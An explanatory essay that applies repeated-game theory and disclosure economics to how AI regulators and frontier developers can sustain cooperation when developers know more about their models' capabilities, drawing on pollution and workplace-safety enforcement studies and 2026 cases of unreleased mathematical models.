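# How a regulator and an AI developer can sustain cooperation when the developer knows more about its models

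## What each side knows, wants and can do

Regulating advanced AI means overseeing the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their models write software, carry out research tasks and operate computers, and some of these skills would also help a criminal break into a hospital's network. Governments want to know about such abilities before the public can use them. But the companies hold most of the evidence, and governments see much of it only when a company chooses to share it.

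Cooperation is risky for both sides, because the government can use what a candid company tells it to punish the company instead of helping, and the company can use the government's leniency to hide a problem instead of fixing it. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide, can help work out when both will behave well anyway. Scholars have long applied it to older versions of the same problem, such as pollution control and tax collection.

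### The two parties

The developer wants revenue, a lead over its rivals and the freedom to keep training larger models. It also wants to avoid a disaster that would be blamed on it, and many of its staff care about safety for its own sake. "Regulator" here means any public body that oversees developers, including testing institutes without legal powers. The regulator wants to prevent serious harm without losing the benefits of the technology. It has a small staff and answers to politicians whose priorities change.

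These aims overlap a good deal, but they diverge because delays and hazards harm different parties. A month's delay may lose the developer sales and perhaps its lead, while barely affecting the regulator. If a hazard slips through, the harm falls mostly on the public, and the developer bears only part of it.

Many of the dealings between the regulator and the developer are discretionary actions, meaning helpful or harmful acts that no enforceable rule requires or forbids. Suppose a company's own tests suggest that its next model is unusually good at breaking into computer systems. The company can tell the regulator that week, open the model to outside testers, delay the release, or stay silent and release it on schedule. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) recommends outside access, independent audits and, if the results are worrying enough, delay.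 It also advises developers not to promise customers or investors a fixed launch date, which is shrewd because such a promise makes a later delay far more expensive.

The regulator can inspect, publicise what it finds, or impose a sanction where the law allows. It can also give the company time to fix problems, or forbear, which means declining to use a power it has.

Each side cooperates when it gives up a short-term gain at the other's expense because it expects the other to do the same, and defects when it takes the gain. For the developer, defection is evasion, such as concealing a bad test result or running a weaker test than it promised. The regulator can defect by exploiting the developer's openness. Suppose a company makes a self-report, disclosing a breach or a dangerous capability before anyone else finds it. If the regulator uses that report to bring a prosecution it could not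 otherwise have brought, other companies will conclude that they are safer not reporting.

Few of the public bodies that deal with AI developers have much power to compel them. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models only with the companies' agreement, while the Federal Trade Commission can demand documents and sue, but under general consumer and competition law. Britain's AI Security Institute also depends on the companies' consent. The European Union's AI Office can demand information, evaluate a model and seek fines. Among US states, California can take the largest developers to court under a statute written for them, and New York will be able to do so from January 2027.

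### Three gaps in knowledge

Private information is something one party knows and the other can only infer. The developer has at least three kinds, which are worth distinguishing because evidence that resolves the regulator's uncertainty about one may not reduce its uncertainty about the others.

The most discussed gap between what the developer and the regulator know concerns what a model can do, including its dangerous uses, as revealed by tests, training and internal use. Another concerns what safety measures cost the developer. If a company says that six more weeks of testing would let a competitor take the market, the regulator cannot easily tell whether this is true, and a company that could afford the delay has an incentive to say the same. The remaining gap concerns whether the developer runs the promised tests at full strength, acts on the results and restricts access where it said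 it would.

A regulator usually sees only an outcome that reflects the model's capabilities, the developer's costs and the developer's conduct together. For example, a developer that postpones a launch "for safety" may have found a hazard. It may also have found nothing and be waiting at little cost for new chips, or the product may not work yet. Testing the model would help show whether there is a hazard but would reveal almost nothing about the developer's costs. Reading the company's internal records might settle how it behaved but would not reveal a capability that nobody has looked for.

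The developer also cannot be sure whether the regulator will honour an informal promise of leniency, or whether the regulator has the money and political backing to carry out a threat. Still, the developer has the larger information advantage. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry and urged policymakers to "trust but verify".

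### Why the gap in capability information is so wide

All regulated companies know their products better than their regulators do, but the gap is larger than usual in AI.

For nearly twelve weeks in 2026, and quite possibly longer, people inside OpenAI could use a model that the public could not. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced the model's solution to a famous question about the motion of fluids that had stood for some ninety years. On 6 October the company put 722 mathematical manuscripts online, in 372 groups, which by its account solve or significantly advance hundreds of open problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributed these results to the same unreleased model, which it called an "internal frontier model". The model was still not public at the end of November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos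 matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

Such a lag is normal. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* notes that in May the company had shared another result from a model that was still under evaluation and had not been released. Developers use their models internally for research and engineering before they sell them, and they learn from that use. After an earlier success, at the 2025 mathematical olympiad for school students, someone at OpenAI remarked that staff at such companies "usually know where frontier capabilities are months before anyone else", but added that this particular result had surprised many of OpenAI's own researchers. The programmer Simon Willison quoted both statements on his blog. The developer knows more than the regulator, but some of what a regulator would most like to hear about surprises the company too, so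 a company that failed to report a capability may have hidden it or missed it.

A test's result also depends on how hard the tester tries. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reported that nearly all the October results came from a single AI agent answering a single prompt. The average one took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a product anyone can buy. The solution to the fluid problem came after 88 hours, with roughly 10,000 coordinating agents working on several prize problems at once, according to NDTV Profit's *What's Navier-Stokes?*. A tester who ran one agent for an afternoon might have concluded in good faith that the model couldn't solve the problem.

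A failed test is therefore weak evidence of inability, because test results show only the minimum a model can do. Even a perfect score can reveal little about a model's limits. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* noted that OpenAI turned to open problems because its existing mathematics tests had saturated, meaning that the model's scores had reached the top of the scale. An outside body with only those tests could not have measured how much more the model could do. Shevlane and colleagues add that a company's researchers understand a model's design and have deeper access than an outsider who can only send it questions, and that users keep finding new ways to prompt a model after its release.

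Knowledge of what AI can do also goes out of date quickly. The October manuscripts included a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known open question about the prime numbers. Forty-five days later, a mathematician at Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, announced a proof of the full hypothesis, which he had found while working with the company's model Claude. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reported that independent mathematicians had confirmed the proof with several proof-checking programs. An official's October assessment of what AI could do in this area of mathematics would have been wrong by the end of November, and government reports often take longer than that to clear for publication.

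The developer also decides what to show. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to the model and published the results it judged significant. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, it did not publish the prompts or the model's name. Dividing the 372 groups of results by the 4,000 problems gives about 9 per cent, but this is not a success rate, because a group can hold several results and OpenAI left out successes it thought minor. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland asked OpenAI to release the problems the model had failed to solve, which would tell outsiders far more about its limits than additional proofs would.

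Publication also does not close the gap at once. About 42 per cent of the main results came with a version that a computer can check line by line; for the rest, somebody has to read the argument. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that led to the withdrawal of one manuscript and two others that relied on it. Later in October, OpenAI announced a result in mathematical physics but withheld the 1,147-page proof while five outside physicists examined the claim. On 10 November the physicists said they were satisfied and released the computer-checkable code. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes them as saying that they "do not claim to fully understand" the written proof.

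Mathematics is, if anything, a favorable case for outsiders trying to learn what a model can do. A proof is harmless, a machine can often verify it, and a company that has one wants to publicize it. Most of this does not hold for the ability to attack computer networks. The developer may prefer to keep quiet about it, a convincing demonstration may itself be dangerous, and outsiders cannot download the evidence and debate it in public. If information about capabilities is this hard to get when the developer is eager to advertise them, a regulator should expect to know much less about the capabilities that worry it.

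### Why rules leave so much to discretion

Better rules can make the regulator and the developer less reliant on goodwill, but they cannot settle what each side must do in every circumstance. Economists call a contract with such gaps incomplete, and the idea applies equally to statutes.

A rule cannot require developers to report a specific capability that nobody has imagined yet. Legislators also often decide which models a rule covers by the amount of computation used in training, because it is easy to measure. One OpenAI model answered some questions with a single agent and another with a swarm of thousands, and a training threshold would not distinguish between the two uses. Bommasani and colleagues accept that thresholds are imperfect but necessary, and they want policymakers to be able to change what is measured as well as the cutoff. To change the measure, legislators need to know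 what the current one misses, and developers are the people most likely to know.

Other duties are easy to describe but hard to enforce. For example, a rule could set a minimum period for testing before release, an option that Shevlane and colleagues raise. An inspector can check how long the testing lasted, but it is much harder to prove to a court whether the testers looked hard for problems. A company that wants to find nothing can avoid looking hard, however long the required period is.

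The usual remedy for unforeseen cases is a broad standard, such as a duty to take reasonable care. Someone must then decide afterwards what was reasonable, which gives the regulator discretion. Rules can reduce how much the two parties depend on each other's good conduct, and in a slow-moving industry they may reduce it to very little. That dependence will remain high while models change every few months.

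### Six terms from game theory

To say when good conduct is also in a party's interest, one needs a few terms. The figures in the examples are illustrations.

A *payoff* is the total value of an outcome to one party, counting everything that party cares about. If a delay costs a developer 40 in lost sales but saves it 15 in legal risk, its payoff from delaying is minus 25.

An *equilibrium* is a combination of strategies, one for each party, in which neither can gain by changing only its own. An equilibrium need not be good for either party. For example, it can be an equilibrium for the developer never to speak up, because a developer that did would only be punished, and a regulator that became lenient would still learn nothing new if the developer didn't believe the change.

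A party's *type* is the hidden characteristic that determines its conduct. Two developers can have identical safety policies even though one intends to comply and the other intends to evade the rules as soon as a rival pulls ahead.

A *belief* is the probability that one party assigns to the other being of a given type. If a regulator thinks there is a 0.8 probability that a developer is sincere, it should lower that probability when it finds an incident the developer had concealed.

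In a *repeated game*, the same parties face the same kind of choice repeatedly and can respond to what happened before. A developer that brings a new model to the same testers every few months is in a repeated game, and how open it is about one model may affect how the testers treat the next.

Finally, the *discount parameter*, *w*, is the weight a party puts on the next period's payoff relative to this one's, taking into account the chance that the relationship continues. If a developer values money three months from now at 98 per cent of money today, and sees a 90 per cent chance that the regulator will still exist then, its *w* is 0.98 × 0.90, or about 0.88. If an election reduced that chance to 50 per cent, *w* would fall to 0.49, even though the developer was just as patient as before.

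## Working out whether cooperation can last

To judge whether a firm will keep cooperating, a regulator has to compare what the firm could gain by cheating now with what it would lose later. *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (Scholz, 1984) reduces that comparison to four payoffs for each side and a discount parameter, *w*. Its main example is air pollution, where the costs are easier to picture than in AI.

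### The enforcement dilemma

A factory has to cut its hydrocarbon emissions. The law requires a scrubber, a device that cleans exhaust gas, but the firm may know a cheaper method that works better. The firm can comply in good faith or evade. The agency can be flexible and accept any method that reduces pollution, or enforce the rule to the letter. Each side chooses without knowing the other's choice. The table gives the firm's payoff in millions of dollars a year (negative because they are costs) and the agency's payoff in tons of pollution removed.

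| | Agency is flexible | Agency enforces to the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | Firm: *r* = −2. Agency: *R* = 100 | Firm: *s* = −4. Agency: *T* = 125 |
| Firm evades | Firm: *t* = −1. Agency: *S* = 50 | Firm: *p* = −3. Agency: *P* = 75 |

The letters stand for temptation, reward, punishment and the "sucker" payoff, which goes to whoever cooperates with a cheat.

Four of the eight figures are rough estimates from two cases that Scholz investigated in different Californian districts. In one, a firm and its agency agreed on changes to the production process that cut emissions by more than the scrubber would have. The changes cost the firm perhaps $2 million a year and, Scholz estimated, cut emissions by 100 tons. In the other, a firm fought a similar rule in court, delayed its own modernisation for several years, and finally installed the smallest scrubber the law allowed. That probably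 cost it over $3 million a year and removed 75 tons at best. Because the two cases involved different firms in different places, the gap between *r* and *p* does not measure the effect of cooperation.

The remaining four figures are hypothetical. In the *t* and *S* case, the firm exaggerates how much pollution it has cut and the agency believes it. In the *s* and *T* case, the firm spends $1.5 million on its own improvements, and the agency then insists on a $2.5 million scrubber as well. The firm and agency that did cooperate worried about both possibilities. The firm had to develop its method without formal approval, and the agency had to consent without knowing whether the firm's estimates were accurate. The firm sent formal letters about its progress, which the agency would discuss only unofficially, by phone.

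If the two sides meet only once, they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by defecting whatever the other does. Evasion costs the firm $1 million instead of $2 million if the agency is flexible, and $3 million instead of $4 million if it is strict. By being strict, the agency removes 125 tons instead of 100 if the firm complies, and 75 instead of 50 if it evades. So both defect, and they remove 75 tons at a cost of $3 million, when they could have removed 100 tons for $2 million by cooperating.

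### When the future is worth more than cheating

Now let the same firm and agency meet every year, and let the agency play tit for tat. It starts out flexible, and after that it is strict with a firm that evaded in the previous round and flexible with a firm that complied. The firm's total payoff, with each later year weighted by another factor of *w*, depends on its plan:

- Always comply: *r* + *wr* + *w*²*r* + … = *r* / (1 − *w*)
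- Always evade: *t* + *wp* + *w*²*p* + … = *t* + *wp* / (1 − *w*)
- Alternate, evading first: *t* + *ws* + *w*²*t* + … = (*t* + *ws*) / (1 − *w*²)

Multiplying the payoffs of the first two plans by (1 − *w*) shows that complying is better when *r* > *t*(1 − *w*) + *wp*, which rearranges to *w* > (*t* − *r*)/(*t* − *p*). The same steps show that complying beats alternating when *w* > (*t* − *r*)/(*r* − *s*). Robert Axelrod, whose work on repeated games Scholz was extending, had shown that if neither alternative to complying does better against tit for tat, no other plan does.

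A firm that has already cheated and is thinking of coming back faces a harder choice, because the agency will be strict in the next round and the firm must comply through it at a cost of *s*. That adds two more conditions, *w* > (*p* − *s*)/(*r* − *s*) and *w* > (*p* − *s*)/(*t* − *p*). The four fractions share two numerators and two denominators. When *t* − *r* is the larger numerator, *r* − *s* is the smaller denominator; when *p* − *s* is the larger numerator, *t* − *p* is the smaller denominator. Only two of the fractions can therefore be the largest, and the firm should cooperate, whatever it did last year, when

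*w* > the larger of (*t* − *r*)/(*r* − *s*) and (*p* − *s*)/(*t* − *p*).

With the figures in the table, both fractions equal 1/2, so the threshold is 0.5. Cheating saves the firm $1 million this year, but if it then makes amends, it pays $4 million next year instead of $2 million. The loss is twice the gain, so the firm gains from cheating only if it values a dollar next year at less than 50 cents today.

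Most firms value it at more than that. Financial experts at the time put the cost of capital for an average industrial company at 18 to 20 per cent a year, and Scholz converted 20 per cent to a *w* of 0.8. (Dividing 1 by 1.2 gives 0.83, so he rounded down, which makes cooperation look slightly harder to sustain.) He also assumed that the relationship was almost certain to continue. With *w* at 0.8, always complying costs the firm $10 million in present value, alternating between compliance and evasion costs $11.7 million, and always evading costs $13 million.

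With the agency's payoffs, the formula also gives a threshold of 25/50, or 0.5, so an agency that cares little about next year will be tempted to accept a firm's concessions and then get tough.

### Tit for tat as an enforcement rule

The agency can follow this rule without knowing the firms' costs. It needs a relaxed routine, a strict routine, a standard of acceptable compliance and a record of what each firm did last time. It can find a workable standard by trial and error.

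Under the rule, a firm that always evades can exploit the agency only once. The rule also gives an evasive firm a reason to reform, since one round of good conduct restores the relaxed treatment. Scholz contrasted this with a blacklist that permanently denies cooperation to any firm with too many evasions. The blacklist is a stronger deterrent, but a firm already on it has nothing to gain by improving.

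Whether cooperation lasts depends as much on what it costs the firm as on how the agency responds to evasion. In Scholz's second invented example, on workplace safety, the threshold started at 0.67. When the agency got better at monitoring firms that were largely cooperating, but no better at monitoring evasive ones, cooperating cost a firm about 1.6 per cent more and the threshold rose to 0.92, which few firms would meet. Demanding a higher standard of compliance also raises the threshold. Letting cooperative firms use methods that were 10 per cent cheaper lowered it to 0.23, and lighter penalties for firms with a good record and firms under relaxed enforcement lowered it to 0.24. The size of the maximum penalty cancelled out of that last calculation, leaving only the difference in how the agency treated cooperative and evasive firms. A regulator that is equally hard on all firms removes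 most of their incentive to cooperate.

### A developer in a race

The same arithmetic applies to an AI developer that has found a dangerous capability in its next model. The developer cooperates if it reports the result and delays the release until the problem is fixed, and evades if it hides the result and launches on time. A flexible regulator agrees to a workable timetable, while a strict one demands every test it can think of and seeks whatever sanctions the law allows. The payoffs below are the factory's, reused as an illustration, and are not estimates for any company.

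If a rival is close behind, launching on time wins customers who would otherwise go elsewhere, so evasion costs the developer $0.5 million instead of $1 million. With *t* at −0.5, the first fraction becomes 1.5/2 and the threshold rises to 0.75. A developer with a *w* of 0.8 still cooperates, but by a small margin.

In another case, there is no rival, but the relationship has a 10 per cent chance of ending each year, perhaps because a new government closes the testing body. The developer's *w* falls from 0.8 to 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. That is still well above the original threshold of 0.5, so the developer cooperates.

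Cooperation can't last when the two changes are combined, because 0.72 is below 0.75. An official who studied the race and the politics separately could correctly conclude that neither was a problem on its own.

In the combined case, constant compliance costs the developer $7.14 million in today's money, constant evasion costs $8.21 million, and alternating between the two costs $7.02 million, so the developer's best plan is to cheat, make amends and cheat again. A regulator looking for an open breakdown in relations would miss this pattern, and might even take each apology as evidence that its approach was working.

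Because the margin is small, a modest concession can reverse the result. If the regulator accepted safeguards that cut the cost of both *t* and *r* by 10 per cent, the threshold would drop to about 0.61 and the developer would cooperate again. But the illustration understates how hard it is to sustain cooperation in a race, because a close rival makes an honest delay more expensive as well as making evasion more profitable. If that added $0.25 million to the cost of complying, whether the regulator was flexible or strict, the threshold in a race would be 0.875, and cooperation would fail even with a *w* of 0.8.

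### What moves the numbers for AI developers

Rivals mainly affect the payoffs, and they don't affect every developer equally. Scholz cites his work with Syng Rhee, which found that firms falling behind their peers were the most likely to break the law. If AI is similar, a regulator should worry more about a developer that has just lost its lead than about the leader, even if the leader's models are more dangerous.

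Whether cooperation lasts also depends on what a developer expects its rivals to do. Chester Bowles, drawing on his time at the office that ran American price controls during the Second World War, estimated that about 20 per cent of firms will obey any rule and about 5 per cent will always disobey. He thought the other 75 per cent would probably comply, but only if the threat to punish the 5 per cent was convincing. A developer also loses much less of its lead from a delay if its competitors have to delay too. A regulator that lets one developer get away with evasion may therefore raise the threshold for cooperation for all the others.

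Political turnover affects cooperation by changing *w*. If an election halved the developer's *w* from 0.8 to 0.4, cooperation would end even without a race. Voluntary arrangements like those of the American and British testing bodies are probably more exposed to turnover than statutory ones, because a new government can drop a voluntary agreement without going to the legislature.

Cooperation is harder to sustain when both sides know when it will end. In the last round, neither side has future cooperation to lose, so both defect. Since the regulator will be strict in that round regardless, the developer gains nothing by behaving well in the round before, so both defect then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Real people rarely reason so many steps ahead. Still, a testing agreement that expires on a fixed date gives both sides a reason to behave worse as the date approaches,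 which a rolling agreement avoids.

The pace of AI development, however, makes cooperation easier to sustain. A company that brings a new model to the same testers every three months plays four rounds a year, and an annual *w* of 0.72 is about 0.92 per quarter. The threshold stays at 0.75 even when every payoff is divided by four, because it depends only on ratios between payoffs. The developer in the combined case would therefore cooperate. But frequent contact takes staff. Scholz cites earlier research in which the US workplace-safety agency had one inspector for every 1,515 sites, while California's milk and dairy division, which had a reputation for cooperation, had one for every 63.

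The most serious threat to cooperation may be a belief that one technical lead will settle the contest for good. Even if it is false, this belief raises *t*, because evasion might win the prize, and lowers *w*, because the winner might never need the regulator's goodwill again. For example, if the prize is worth $100 million and hiding a bad test result makes the developer one percentage point more likely to win it, *t* rises by $1 million, from −1 to 0. The threshold becomes 2/2, or 1, and no developer that discounts the future at all can meet it.

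However, a company that had won such a contest would have more to lose than ever from a conflict with its government, as long as the government could still penalize it. If strict enforcement cost developers $3 million more a year, so that *p* was −6 and *s* was −7, the threshold would fall from 1 to 0.4 despite the prize. The prize's effect on cooperation therefore depends on whether the developer expects a decisive lead to put it beyond the regulator's power. If it does, no promise about future treatment will influence it much, and the regulator has to rely on checks that work before the release. If it doesn't, a large prize can help the regulator, provided that developers trust the regulator not to apply the harsher treatment to those that comply.

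### Testing the model on workplace safety

The best evidence on whether this strategy works comes from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US agency that enforces workplace-safety rules. In *Cooperative Regulatory Enforcement and the Politics of Administrative Effectiveness*, Scholz (1991) compared state-level enforcement and injury rates and found that enforcement reduced injuries more where it was cooperative.

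Looking back on this result in *Enforcement Policy and Corporate Misconduct*, Scholz (1997) described cooperative strategies that punished less often but more heavily. Some agencies overlook minor violations when a firm's overall record is good, impose large penalties on deliberate violators, and relax again once a firm has shown good faith, which is close to tit for tat. The comparison between states has a weakness, because enforcement styles were not assigned at random. A state where employers and inspectors already get along may have both gentler enforcement and safer factories for that reason.

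In the same 1991 study, Scholz found that the people the rules were meant to protect, the policy's beneficiaries, "oppose and sabotage" cooperation even though it served them better. He explained this by treating the dealings between agency and firm as a game nested inside a larger political one, in which the beneficiaries have to control an agency whose work they can't observe closely. They can count citations, but when an inspector overlooks a violation, they can't easily tell whether the firm fixed something more dangerous in return or just talked the inspector out of a citation. According to Scholz, mistrust of official discretion seems to be the main reason such groups insist on a rule of "if you see it, cite it".

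Political pressure to look tough can leave the agency with no reason to be flexible. In the pollution example, suppose that looking tough brings the agency political support worth 26 tons of pollution. Its payoff from permanent conflict rises from 75 to 101, which is more than the 100 it gets from mutual cooperation. Pressure to be lenient is just as damaging. Scholz calculated that if industry's support for leniency were worth the same 26 tons, the agency would be lenient whatever firms did, and firms would evade every year. An AI regulator that forgoes a sanction in return for early disclosure should expect campaigners to suspect that it is being lenient to win industry's support, and as outsiders they will have little evidence either way.

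Scholz and Gray (1997), in *Can government facilitate cooperation?*, followed 6,842 plants from 1979 to 1985 and compared two kinds of inspection. Routine inspections reduced injuries only when the inspector imposed a penalty. Inspections that followed a worker's complaint reduced injuries with or without a penalty. Scholz and Gray concluded that a complaint shows managers that their workers don't trust the plant's safety, while a routine visit changes little unless it leads to a penalty. The first result fits tit for tat, in which an inspector who finds evasion has to respond. The second suggests that some firms need information about a problem more than they need an incentive to fix it.

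Gray and Scholz's earlier study of the same plants, *A Behavioral Approach to Compliance* (1989), provides further evidence for this. They estimated each plant's chance of a penalty and the penalty's likely size, then tested how changes in both, and actual penalties at that plant, affected later injuries. They predicted that 10 per cent more inspections with penalties would reduce accidents by about 2 per cent. Raising the number of such inspections reduced injuries by about 75 per cent more than raising the average fine by the same proportion. Most of a penalty's effect on the penalised plant came one and two years afterwards.

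These results are hard to reconcile with any theory in which firms carefully weigh costs against benefits. A 10 per cent increase in the average fine was only $70, so the average fine was about $700, a trivial sum for plants that averaged over 500 workers. Gray and Scholz also found that an unexpected jump in accidents was almost entirely reversed within three years. They argued that managers attend to whatever is going wrong at the moment, and that a penalty works by drawing their attention to safety. The formula for *w* describes what a firm should do once it has seen the problem and worked out its interests. A developer that watches one regulator closely may come closer to doing this than a factory manager does, but it can also neglect a hazard without deciding to.

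Others had found weaker effects of OSHA enforcement, or none. One worry is that inspectors choose plants where injuries are already high and would fall anyway. Gray and Scholz checked for this and other biases in a follow-up, *Do OSHA Inspections Reduce Injuries?* (1991), and concluded that these did not significantly change the estimate. The sample is still unusual, because inspectors visited about 26 per cent of its plants each year, compared with 2.3 per cent of all the workplaces OSHA covered in 1980. These plants could expect another inspection before long, as the theory of repeated games requires.

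Construction is a useful contrast because the site, workforce and production process usually change with every project. Morantz's *Has Devolution Injured American Workers?* describes it as the closest to a one-round game of all the industries OSHA covers. The paper compares states that run their own safety programmes with states that leave enforcement to the federal agency. State inspectors typically cited fewer violations and collected lower fines per violation. Stricter federal enforcement was associated with fewer nonfatal injuries but, puzzlingly, more deaths. Firms in the federal states may have reported fewer of their injuries, or each style of enforcement may be better at preventing a different kind of accident. Morantz's *Construction Site Regulation and OSHA Decentralization* found that repeat inspections significantly reduced later violations only under the federal regime. That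 is roughly what one would expect if mild enforcement fails where firms have little reason to care about the next inspection.

Some scholars doubt that the cooperative approach deserves its reputation. Rechtschaffen (2000), reviewing environmental enforcement, argued that deterrence works and that compliance suffers without meaningful sanctions. This is strong evidence against replacing penalties with advice, but weaker evidence against tit for tat, which depends on penalties. Rechtschaffen also wanted a reformed system with more flexibility and more help for firms trying to comply. The practical disagreement is largely about whether an agency under pressure from industry will penalize firms that evade the rules, and the workplace studies can't settle that for AI.

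### What the threshold leaves open

Cooperation can last when *w* is above the threshold, but it isn't guaranteed. Permanent conflict is also an equilibrium, however patient the two sides are, because neither side gains by being the only one to cooperate.

There are many equilibria between these extremes. For example, the agency could insist on strict treatment every fifth year, and a patient enough firm would accept this, because paying $4 million once and $2 million four times averages $2.4 million a year, which is still less than $3 million. This illustrates the folk theorem, a general result in game theory that a repeated game has a vast range of equilibria when players care enough about the future. The formula therefore doesn't determine how a regulator and a developer should divide the gains from cooperating, and they can fail to cooperate because they disagree about the division.

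Scholz argued that firms mostly follow routines but reach the good outcome by reviewing them from time to time and copying competitors that are doing better. As long as a firm is more likely than not to switch to the cheaper plan, cooperation spreads. If firms choose correctly 90 per cent of the time, about 90 per cent of them end up cooperating. This is plausible for thousands of factories under stable rules, but less so for a handful of AI developers whose models, rivals and laws may all change before anyone has time to learn from experience. These developers would probably have to agree in advance on what counts as cooperation.

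The model also assumes that each side knows what the other did by the end of each round. An AI regulator often won't know. It may also see a breach where there was none, which calls for a more patient rule than tit for tat. Scholz suggested treating slow discovery as a longer round. If the agency needs two years to find out whether a firm complied, a *w* of 0.8 becomes 0.64; with three years it becomes 0.51, and with four, 0.41. So even in the original pollution example, cooperation fails once discovery takes much more than three years.

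A race leaves the regulator far less time to discover an evasion. With the threshold at 0.75 and an annual *w* of 0.8, evasion is worthwhile for the developer if discovery takes more than about fifteen months. A 10 per cent yearly chance that the relationship will end reduces this to about ten months. If the regulator can never find out what the developer did, evasion is worthwhile however much the developer values the future.

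## Getting the developer to reveal what its models can do

To find out what a model can do, the regulator can ask the developer, make reporting better for the developer than staying silent, or run its own tests. How much the regulator learns by asking depends on whether it can check the developer's answer.

### When the developer's word is all there is

A developer may tell the regulator that its new model poses little risk without offering any evidence. Economists call such a claim *cheap talk*, because the developer could make it just as easily if it were false, and nobody can verify it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that cheap talk can still convey some information if the two sides want roughly the same outcome, but conveys less as their interests diverge.

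Suppose a model's risk is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100, and only the developer knows where. The regulator wants restrictions that match the risk, while the developer wants them 10 points lighter. If the regulator believed exact figures, the developer of a model with a risk of 60 would report 50. The regulator would learn to add 10, the developer would subtract more, and exact figures would soon give the regulator no information.

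A vaguer report can still be credible. Suppose the developer says only "low" or "high", and both sides understand "low" to mean a risk below 70. The regulator sets restrictions in the middle of the reported range, at 35 after "low" and 85 after "high". A developer whose risk is 70 would like restrictions of 60, which is 25 points from both, so it has no preference between them. With any lower risk it prefers to say "low", and with any higher risk "high", so it has no reason to lie. The regulator's typical error (the root mean square) falls from 29 points with no report to 18.

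If the developer wants restrictions 20 points lighter than the regulator does, perhaps because a rival is catching up, the dividing line moves to 90. "Low" then covers nine-tenths of all models, and the regulator's typical error is 25 points, only slightly smaller than if the developer had said nothing. Once the developer wants restrictions 25 points lighter, its reports carry no information. A race therefore makes the developer's assurances less informative when the regulator needs them more.

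In both versions of the example, "high" covers a narrower range than "low", so a warning is more informative than a reassurance. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "Critical" level of its own safety framework. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had. But a regulator shouldn't believe every warning, because a company that is raising money may have a motive to exaggerate how powerful its model is. In this case OpenAI had a reason not to exaggerate, because the Critical level required stronger safeguards during development and before release.

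### Why silence should give a developer away

The regulator can check a test result if the developer hands over the records. Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981) showed that, under certain conditions, a party that can prove the facts will voluntarily disclose almost all of them.

Suppose a model's risk level is equally likely to be 0, 50 or 100. The developer has test results that prove the level, and wants the regulator to think the risk is low. If every developer stayed silent, the regulator would assume the average, 50, so a developer at level 0 does better by publishing its results. The regulator then knows that a silent developer is at 50 or 100 and assumes 75, so a developer at level 50 publishes too. Only developers at level 100 are left, and the regulator treats silence as proof of the highest risk. Economists call this *unravelling*.

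Unravelling lets a regulator learn everything by assuming the worst when a developer stays silent, but only if the regulator knows that the developer has results. If the regulator thinks the developer may have none, the developer can hide bad results by staying silent, as Dye (1985) showed for managers who withhold information from investors.

Suppose the chance of having no results is one half. Of six typical developers, three have no results, and their models have an average risk of 50. The other three have results showing risk levels of 0, 50 and 100. The developers at 0 and 50 publish, which leaves four silent developers with an average risk of (50 + 50 + 50 + 100) / 4, or 62.5. The regulator treats each silent developer's model as a 62.5, so the developer with the level-100 model stays silent, and the regulator treats the three without results as riskier than they are on average.

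How much a developer benefits from silence depends on how plausible it is that it has no results. The regulator treats silence as 87.5 if only one developer in ten has no results, and as about 52 if nine in ten have none. So a regulator gains a good deal from learning which tests a developer ran, even before it sees any results. AI developers can often plausibly claim to have no results, since some capabilities surprise even the researchers who built the model.

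### The incentive not to test

A regulator that requires developers to hand over whatever test results they have, but doesn't require them to run tests, can end up knowing less than before.

Voluntary disclosure makes testing attractive because a developer can publish a good result and hide a bad one. In the example with six developers, where a lower rating is better, those that test end up with ratings of 0, 50 and 62.5, an average of 37.5, while those that don't test get 62.5. But if the regulator knew that every developer could test cheaply, it would stop believing that silent developers had no results, and all but those with the worst results would end up disclosing them.

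Compulsory disclosure stops a developer from hiding a bad result, but it can also discourage testing. Suppose a model is equally likely to be at level 0, 50 or 100, and the resulting restrictions would cost the developer nothing at level 0, $50 million at level 50 and $200 million at level 100, where the regulator blocks the release. A developer that tests can expect to lose about $83 million. If the regulator treats an untested model as level 50, a developer that doesn't test loses only $50 million. It therefore has good reason not to test, in which case neither it nor the regulator learns the model's level.

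The regulator can reverse this by making it more expensive not to test. If it treated every untested model as a level 100, not testing would cost the developer $200 million, so the developer would test. But the developer might run only a weak test, and an inspector would struggle to prove that the test was weak.

Developers' own policies can create the same incentive not to investigate what their models can do. OpenAI took on new obligations when it placed Astra at the Critical level, and it could have avoided or postponed them by not investigating. It investigated anyway and published the result, so the incentive isn't always decisive. Still, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) warns that pressure to publish details of internal governance could discourage developers from examining their own practices closely.

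### Making it pay to report

A developer that has broken a rule will report itself only if that is cheaper than keeping quiet. If the fine is $50 million and the regulator has a 20 per cent chance of detecting the breach, keeping quiet costs the developer $10 million on average. It will therefore report if the reduced fine for self-reporters is below $10 million. If reporting also brings extra scrutiny that costs the developer $3 million, the reduced fine has to be below $7 million.

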